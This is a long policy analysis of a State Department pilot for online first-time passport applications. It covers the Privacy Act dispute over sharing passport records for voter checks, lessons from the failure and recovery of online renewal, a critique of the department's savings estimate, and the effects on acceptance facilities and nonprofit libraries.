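Political Wire's *State Department Considering Passport Records* (2026) reports that a department spokesperson said any sharing should keep personal data safe, discourage fraud and support "the integrity of U.S. citizenship". The plan also fits an executive order on elections that Trump signed in March 2026, which directs federal agencies to send each state a list of confirmed adult citizens. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is to compile the lists from its own data, Social Security records and other federal databases.

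Supporters can point to a 6–3 Supreme Court ruling in September that, as described by Namer (2026), a radio commentator who favors the plan, let DHS give local governments citizenship information about registered voters. But the ruling came on an emergency petition, so the Court may have decided only what DHS could do while the case continued. The ruling also doesn't establish whether the State Department may add a new use for passport records.

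EPIC filed comments opposing the notice on November 23. It argues that the department collected this information to issue passports, that checking voters is a wholly separate activity, and that adding the new purpose retroactively would violate the Privacy Act. It also argues that none of the legal authorities the department cited supports the change, although its public summary doesn't list them. EPIC wants the department to withdraw the notice.

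### Are voter checks compatible with issuing passports?

The State Department's best argument for using passport records in voter checks may come from its own earlier notices. In a version archived in 2012, the department wrote that it used passport records to establish citizenship and identity "for a variety of legal purposes", including Social Security benefits, job applications, estate settlements and law enforcement. Voting in federal elections legally requires citizenship, so the department could present voter checks as another such purpose.

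But most of those examples involve someone claiming a benefit or a job, or settling an estate, which is quite different from a government search through millions of voters. And if "a variety of legal purposes" covered any official use of citizenship data, the compatibility rule would restrict almost nothing.

Courts have not agreed on how strict the rule is. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), a federal appeals court required a concrete relationship between the reason for collecting information and the reason for disclosing it. In 1993, an opinion from the appeals court in Washington, DC, suggested a looser reading, under which a disclosure need only avoid frustrating the original purpose. Disclosures for voter checks would have a good chance of being allowed under the looser reading, but a much lower chance under *Britt*.

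Sharing applicants' information seems most justified when an election office asks the department to confirm one person's citizenship, and least justified when the recipients are the unnamed nonprofits, which don't decide who may vote.

EPIC's objection to retroactive changes is stronger for someone who applied in 2010 than for the pilot's applicants, who all apply after the notice appeared. But few of them will have read the Federal Register, so the application itself should describe the new use.

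As of early December 2026, the department appears not to have publicly answered these objections or revised the notice, and no lawsuit appears to have challenged the notice itself. The 30-day comment period ended on November 22, almost three weeks after the midterm elections. New routine uses usually take effect after that period unless the agency changes them, so the department may already consider the sharing authorized.

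Opponents have gone to court over related plans. A September 2026 complaint published by the watchdog group CREW (2026) challenges the order to compile state citizenship lists. In October, a federal judge ruled that transferring voter data to DHS was illegal, according to News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). That case concerned data going from states to the federal government, whereas the passport proposal would send federal data to the states.

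An applicant who sued on her own would face a difficult case. The Privacy Act allows damages for some intentional violations, but in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) the Supreme Court limited them to proven financial loss. A voter wrongly removed from the rolls might not have lost any money. Opponents would probably do better asking a court to set the notice aside under the Administrative Procedure Act.

### What sharing could mean for a voter

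SAVE, a DHS system that government agencies use to check citizenship and immigration status, is the platform most likely to use passport records. In October 2025, DHS published a notice expanding SAVE to cover citizens by birth and clarifying its use for checking voters. Agencies can start a search with a passport number, according to the DHS notice quoted in Democracy Docket's *In Late, Obscure Notice, DHS Turbocharges Trump’s Voter Purge Database*.

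Passport records could help some voters. Suppose a woman naturalizes, gets a passport and registers to vote, but her Social Security record still lists her as a noncitizen. If an election office relied on that record alone, it might question her registration. Her passport file would show that the State Department had accepted her as a citizen.

But a missing passport record is almost no evidence that someone isn't a citizen. According to the Congressional Research Service, only 48 percent of Americans had a passport in 2024. An election office that treated a missing record as suspicious would mostly flag citizens who had never applied for a passport. Sharing the records would be much safer if states could use them only to confirm citizenship.

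DHS tells states that before removing anyone, they must do more checks whenever SAVE gives an initial result other than "U.S. citizen", and must let people correct their records, according to Route Fifty's *DHS expanding citizenship system for voter verification, despite concerns about potential disenfranchisement* (2025). In Texas, SAVE flagged 2,724 people, about 0.01 percent of the state's voters. They had 30 days to prove their citizenship or lose their registration, so a citizen who missed the letter could be unable to vote.

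### The privacy argument over a single portal

A shared sign-in service can protect privacy by reducing the number of agencies that hold sensitive images. Under Login.gov's usual arrangement, an agency learns that someone passed the identity check but doesn't receive her license or selfie. Login.gov also gives each agency a different account number for the same person, so two agencies can't use that number to match their records.

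This separation is only partial, because agencies that need verified identities may also receive Social Security numbers, which they could match instead. Login.gov's administrators can also produce a report of the agencies a person has reached through the service. As more services move behind America.gov, that report could reveal more about someone's life, and a breach could expose more people.

Critics also worry about new uses of data the government already holds. In its complaint, CREW objects to the "mass centralization and sharing of Americans' data" to decide who may vote. There is no public evidence that anyone has used America.gov questions or Login.gov activity for that purpose. But the passport notice is a reason for the operators to set firm limits now, since an agency can propose new uses years after people provide their information.

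### Would applying on paper avoid this?

Applying on paper avoids most of the new data collection, but it doesn't keep anyone out of the passport records.

| Information | Online pilot | Paper application |
|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date, address and Social Security number | Go to Login.gov, its contractors and the State Department | Go to the State Department through the acceptance facility |
| Driver's license | Photographs go to Login.gov's contractors | The agent inspects it, and a photocopy goes to the State Department |
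| Face | A selfie goes to Login.gov's contractors, and a passport photo to the State Department | A passport photo goes to the State Department |
| Oath | The applicant records her face and voice | The applicant swears it before the agent and signs the form |
| Typing, mouse and device data | Go to fraud contractors and Google | None at the counter |
| Passport record covered by the October notice | Yes | Yes |

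Paper applications have privacy risks too. The acceptance facility mails the applicant's original certificate in the same package as the form with her Social Security number, and several people handle both. The pilot also adds less new data, mainly the oath video, for someone who has already verified her identity with Login.gov to use another agency's services.

An applicant who objects to the video or to Login.gov's fraud tracking can apply on paper at a counter for the same price, but doing so makes no difference to voter checks.

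## What does online renewal suggest about savings, access and failure?

The pilot has no published results yet, so the closest evidence on how it might go is Online Passport Renewal, the State Department's earlier move from paper to the web. The department took the first version offline in 2023 because it worked so badly. The second version now handles more than half of all renewals.

### The first attempt

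The department began developing online renewal in April 2014 and expected to launch it in March 2016, according to Federal News Network. It missed that date by almost six years. The department's inspector general attributed part of the delay to the passport office's reliance on a separate technology office to manage its projects.

An online renewal pilot for federal employees and contractors opened in February 2022. The department admitted 25,000 members of the public in August and another 25,000 in September, then reopened the site on October 11, according to AFAR's *U.S. Temporarily Reopens Pilot Program for Online Passport Renewal*. Applicants had to be at least 25 and have a ten-year passport that had expired or would expire within a year.

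Almost 45,000 people renewed online between February and September 2022, and 93 percent of those who submitted an application said it was easy, according to the Partnership for Public Service. Some had trouble uploading photos, so the department added instructions and improved the upload tool.

By February 2023 the system had received more than 500,000 applications, over ten times as many as it had handled by the previous September.

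Officials told GAO that the department had rolled out the pilot without adequate stress testing. They dated the rollout to December 2022, probably meaning a wider release, since the public rounds had begun in August. A specialist who could decide 200 paper applications a day could decide only eight in the new system. Even so, the department kept 30 to 44 percent of its staff on online applications from early February to mid-April 2023, during that year's backlog. Some specialists printed the applications, decided them on paper and scanned them back in.

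In Government Executive's *How State finally got online passport renewal to stick* (2026), a former State Department employee who worked on the project explained part of what went wrong. The department had written a list of requirements and handed it to technologists without consulting the specialists who would use the system. Applications got lost because of the way the system set up work queues.

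Some applicants who worried about delays unintentionally made the problem worse by applying both online and in person, so specialists had to deal with both applications.

The department shut the service down in stages. It stopped admitting people who created accounts after February 7, 2023, according to BAL's *United States State Department closes pilot program for online passport renewals* (2023). It paused the service on March 8, as AFAR's *You Used to Be Able to Renew Your Passport Online* reported, and took the system offline in mid-April. It said publicly that it wanted to "introduce improvements based on customer feedback". This was true but left out the specialists, who seem to have fared worst.

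Some of Senator Mark Warner's constituents in Virginia complained that they received little or no information about their applications, according to Augusta Free Press. Warner called the service "unacceptable" in a letter quoted in Government Executive's *Lawmakers Have Questions About Online Passport Renewal* (2023). By May 2023, the department had processed more than 99 percent of the pilot applications.

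The 93 percent figure is a reason for caution about early praise for the new pilot. It came from people who had finished a web form when few others were using the system, and who couldn't see the work queues. The department could get equally good survey results in the first months of online first applications and still run into trouble later. Specialists' daily output and the number of applications they have to print would be better warning signs.

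### The second attempt

The department planned to open online renewal to everyone in early 2023, then at the end of that year. Instead it began another test in June 2024, with a limit on the number of applications it accepted each day. Officials wanted to catch problems while they were small and raise the limit gradually, according to *State Department launches beta program for online passport renewal* (Kingston, 2024). Applicants couldn't pay for faster service or have a trip planned in the next eight weeks. Submitting the form canceled their old passport, so anyone whose application got stuck couldn't travel on the old one.

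Online renewal opened fully in September 2024. At first it was no faster than applying by mail, and Fortune (2024) gave a processing time of six to eight weeks for both.

Matt Pierce, who runs passport services, credits the recovery to two changes. The team tested the new version with frontline employees before launch. It also replaced only the part the public sees and left the part specialists use largely as it was, whereas the first version had tried to replace everything at once. Pierce told Federal News Network that the team could now make small fixes quickly instead of waiting six months for a new release.

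By October 2024, passport staff were telling GAO that the online renewal system worked well. More than one million people applied through it in fiscal 2024, according to KSAT's *Record 24.5 million passports issued in 2024 Fiscal Year* (2024).

The most widely repeated results, 7.3 million passports and 94 percent approval, both come from an interview Pierce gave to the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, which its sister site Government Executive carried in May 2026. The 7.3 million figure is for passports issued, not people, so someone who orders a book and a card may count twice. It's unclear whether the figure includes the roughly 565,000 applications from the earlier tests.

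The 94 percent figure reported in 2026 may be an old survey result, since Pierce gave Federal News Network the same number in August 2025. It is also weak evidence about people who abandoned the form or didn't qualify to use it. The share of people who renew online is better evidence, because Americans can still renew by mail for the same fee. That share rose from nearly half of renewals in August 2025 to more than half in May 2026.

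No newer count of completed online renewals seems to be public. In the August 2026 proposal to widen online renewal, the State Department forecasts about 6.28 million online renewals in fiscal 2027, or 60 percent of the total.

The proposal also undercuts one of Pierce's claims. He said in May that renewing takes 20 minutes online and 40 the old way, and that the system had saved Americans more than a million hours. Three months later, the department wrote that the time needed for online and paper renewals was "virtually identical". Perhaps one estimate covers only filling out the form, while the other includes finding a photo and reading the instructions. Until the department explains the difference, the million-hour figure is weak evidence that online renewal saves time.

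### Where the $148.7 million comes from

In the same proposal, the department estimated that online renewal would save $148,685,935 in fiscal 2027. The proposed rule would open the service to Americans abroad and let people renew online with more than a year left on their passports.

| Saving | How the department calculated it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Photos | 2,060,234 applicants × $15 | $30,903,506 |
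| Postage | 6,059,511 applicants × $11.95 | $72,411,156 |
| Travel | 6,059,511 applicants × 6 miles × $0.725 | $26,358,873 |
| Lost wages, overseas | 220,000 applicants × 4 hours × $21.36 | $18,796,800 |
| Staff time, overseas | 220,000 applicants × $0.98 | $215,600 |
| **Total** | | **$148,685,935** |

The department's arithmetic is correct, but it based its estimate of savings on photos on the wrong group of people. In a department survey, 34 percent of online applicants said they got their photo from a post office or another paid service. The other 66 percent got one free. The department multiplied the $15 saving by the 34 percent when it should have used the 66 percent who avoided that expense.

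The 66 percent figure, or 3,999,277 people, gives about $60 million for photos and raises the total to about $177.8 million. That is probably too high, because it assumes that all of them would have paid for a photo if they had renewed by mail, and some people print their own.

The postage and travel estimates are generous too. The department assumes that every mail applicant buys a Priority Mail envelope and makes a special six-mile drive to send it. But it only encourages trackable mail and doesn't require it, and many applicants pass a post office on the way to work. Most of the $72 million in postage savings would also be lost revenue for the Postal Service, so applicants would be better off, but the country as a whole would save only what it costs to carry the envelopes.

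The department's overseas estimates assume that nearly everyone eligible switches to online renewal at once. It counted 220,802 mail-type renewals from abroad and rounded this to 220,000 online renewals, although it expects only 60 percent of all renewals to be online and plans to add countries in phases. At 60 percent, the wage saving would be about $11.3 million. However, the department says renewing online removes two consulate visits, while its calculation counts only one half-day off work.

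The bigger problem is that about $130 million of the total, or 87 percent, comes from renewals inside the United States, where online renewal has been fully open since 2024. Most of those applicants would save the money whether or not the department changed the rule.

If half of the 10.5 million renewals expected in fiscal 2027, or about 5.25 million, would be online even without the rule, the rule could account for at most about 800,000 of the 6.06 million online renewals forecast for the United States. At $26.20 each for postage, travel and the corrected average photo saving, those applicants would save roughly $21 million. Adding the department's full overseas figure of $19 million brings the total to roughly $40 million.

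The $148.7 million figure is a plausible rough estimate of what online renewal as a whole saves applicants in a year, but a poor estimate of what the new rule would add. On these assumptions, the rule's benefits would not exceed $100 million, although the department had said they probably would and that the rule was therefore likely to be "economically significant".

None of the $148.7 million comes from first-time applicants, because they don't use the renewal form.

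### What a first-time applicant would save

The pilot's applicants save less money than people who renew online. The largest renewal saving is postage, but a first-time applicant on the paper route doesn't pay that, because the acceptance facility mails the application. Using the department's own figures for photos and travel, the comparison for a passport book looks like this:

| Cost | On paper | Through the pilot |
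|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $130.00 | $130.00 |
| Execution fee | $35.00 | $35.00 |
| Photo | $15.00 | $0 if the applicant takes it |
| Travel | $4.35 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$184.35** | **$165.00** |

A pilot applicant who doesn't pay for a photo saves $19.35, about a tenth of the cost. If pilot applicants behave like people renewing online, a third will pay for a photo anyway and save only $4.35.

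The travel figure is an average for dropping off a renewal at the local post office. First applicants may have to travel farther, because not every post office takes their applications. Someone who lives 30 miles from a facility would spend $43.50 on the drive.

For most people, the time saved is probably worth more than the cash. The department values an hour at $21.36 for Americans abroad. At that rate, someone who gives up two hours of work to drive to a counter, wait and apply loses time worth $42.72, more than twice the cash saving in the table. But applicants in the pilot also spend time photographing a license, passing a liveness check and recording an oath, and nobody has published how long that takes. Anyone who fails the identity check still has to make the trip.

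### Who gains from applying at home

People who have trouble getting to a passport counter have the most to gain. Officials told the Partnership for Public Service that online renewal helped people with limited mobility, people without transportation and people who can't get away during business hours. Many customers renewed in the evening or on weekends, but the department's phone line for online renewal was at first open only from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays, so the department had to plan longer hours. Pilot applicants will probably apply at similar times, and they have more steps where they could get stuck.

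A phone matters more in the pilot than it did for renewal, because applicants need a working camera for the license, the selfie and the oath, and a library computer may not have one. Someone renewing can borrow a computer and upload one picture. The think tank ITIF (2023) pointed out that the department's account site for online services didn't work fully in Safari, the default browser on iPhones. In August 2025, almost a year after renewal had opened to everyone, the department was still developing a version suited to phones.

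Language is also a concern because the first applicants are new citizens, and some will be more comfortable in a language other than English. During the renewal pilot, the department planned support in Spanish but offered the application only in English. America.gov's chatbot answers in Spanish and French, which doesn't help much if the form and the oath are in English. Sanchez doesn't say which languages the first-passport pilot offers.

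Roughly one in ten adults have no valid driver's license or state ID. Very few of them could use the pilot, because the main alternative it accepts is a current passport. The group probably includes some of the people who find a trip to a counter hardest, such as older people who no longer drive.

Renewal also suggests that people outside the eligibility rules may wait a long time for access. Online renewal has been open since 2024 but still requires applicants to be at least 25, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken expected 65 percent of renewing customers to be able to use the full system. The department forecasts that 60 percent will use it in 2027, which is roughly in line with his expectation but would leave several million people a year renewing on paper.

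### What acceptance facilities could lose

In the pilot, the department presumably keeps the $35 execution fee that would normally go to an acceptance facility. Applicants would then pay the same amount, and the facilities would lose the income.

There appears to be no published total for that income, or a breakdown between the Postal Service and local governments. At $35 each, the department's estimated 12.7 million DS-11 applications a year would bring in about $445 million, or an average of $59,000 for each of the 7,500 facilities. The true total is somewhat lower because some people apply at the department's own passport agencies. The average also covers both busy city post offices and village libraries, which must earn far less.

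The pilot won't take much of this revenue at first. Every 100,000 applicants who move online would cost facilities $3.5 million in fees, less than 1 percent of the total. A post office that also sells the photo would lose up to $50 per customer. Children still have to apply in person, so facilities would have many applications to handle even if the online system became permanent. But a small office that loses half its customers may not be able to keep a trained agent, and families with children would then have to travel farther.

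Some libraries have already lost the fee. The department based its order to nonprofit libraries on the 1920 Passport Act, which it says doesn't authorize nongovernmental organizations to take applications, according to the American Library Association (2026). Some of these libraries had offered the service for decades.

The order took effect on February 13, 2026. Brooklyn Public Library, which had taken applications since 2011, stopped two weeks later, as 6sqft's *Brooklyn Public Library ends passport processing services under federal order* (2026) reported. Libraries that belong to a government can continue.

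Reports differ on how many libraries the order affected. The library association wrote that dozens were affected, while 6sqft, drawing on the Associated Press, reported that hundreds had received notices. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites an estimate of about 1,400. That seems to be the number of nonprofit public libraries in the country, many of which may never have taken passport applications.

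The order's effect varies by state. Nonprofits make up 85 percent of public libraries in Pennsylvania, 56 percent in Maine and 47 percent in New York, according to Newsday. Critics in New York predicted that some libraries would have to cut staff or programs, and that some could close. In *Letter to Sec. Rubio RE Passports at Libraries* (2026), which Senator John Fetterman's office published, members of Congress argued that libraries are among the easiest places for working families and rural residents to apply for passports.

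Libraries also gave help that would be hard to provide through a website. At one library that lost its passport service, staff had helped people who struggled with English and entertained children while their parents filled in forms, according to iNFOnews.ca's *State Department orders nonprofit libraries to stop processing passport applications*. Its customers now had to use the post office down the street.

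In addition to the House's bill, a Senate bill would let certain public libraries collect and keep the fee again (U.S. Senate, 2026). A committee approved it in June, and Congress was still considering the question as of early November.

A Pennsylvanian whose only proof of citizenship is a birth certificate can't use the pilot and may also have lost the passport counter at the local library. If the department wants online applications to make up for fewer counters, it would make sense to keep the counters until people with birth certificates can apply online.

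### Paid helpers and imitation websites

Nobody seems to have measured whether online renewal took business from paid middlemen, so it offers little evidence on whether the pilot will get rid of them, as Rubio promised.

The pilot's effect on demand for paid passport services depends on what the customer is buying. Someone who pays for help choosing and filling in a form might not need it if the questions on America.gov are clear. Someone who pays for speed will probably keep paying. As of August 2025, online renewal had no expedited service, and Sanchez doesn't mention one for the pilot.

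The pilot should reduce appointment fraud, such as the sale of fake Miami slots in 2023, because its applicants don't need appointments. But they could still be deceived by imitation websites, which are harder to recognize than a fake post office would be. Applicants move between two government sites that they may never have used, and someone who used a convincing copy of either one might not realize for weeks that the government hadn't received their application. The department's warning about fraudulent sites helps only people who see it before they search.

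### Where the comparison with renewal breaks down

The second version of online renewal succeeded partly because specialists could keep working much as before. The pilot can't copy that completely because somebody has to watch the oath videos, which no specialist had to do for a paper application or a renewal. If that takes too long or the videos load badly, the department could repeat its 2023 failure even with a good website.

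It also has fewer of the people who fixed the problem last time. Luis Coronado, who led the technology side of online renewal and shared a public service award with Pierce for it, has left the department. The Trump administration closed 18F, a government technology team that had worked on the second version, and turned another, the U.S. Digital Service, into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency. The National Design Studio has taken on some similar work, but it hasn't yet run a passport service through a busy season.

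Of the pilot's applicants, former passport holders seem most similar to renewal customers, but even they may be difficult to serve online. In August 2026, the State Department wrote that it lacked the technology to offer online renewal to people whose passports were more than 15 years old, and that including people with lost or stolen passports would require major changes to adjudication. Less than three months later, it announced a pilot for former holders who don't qualify for the renewal form, including people with passports over 15 years old. The department hasn't publicly explained what changed, but because these applicants use Form DS-11, it may be handling them through a separate system or with more work by hand.

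The comparison is even weaker for new citizens. People who renew have already been through the full check once, so online renewal only had to show that the department could reliably collect a form, a photo and a payment over the internet, not that it could establish a first-time applicant's identity and citizenship that way.

When online renewal failed, it mainly caused delays, and applicants complained to Congress. If the pilot gives a passport to an impostor, the impostor won't complain, and the person whose identity was stolen may not know. A 94 percent approval rating could include responses from impostors who received passports. To learn whether the pilot is safe, the department would have to recheck a random sample of approved applications against the original certificates and the USCIS files, and perhaps send in undercover testers as GAO did at the counters.
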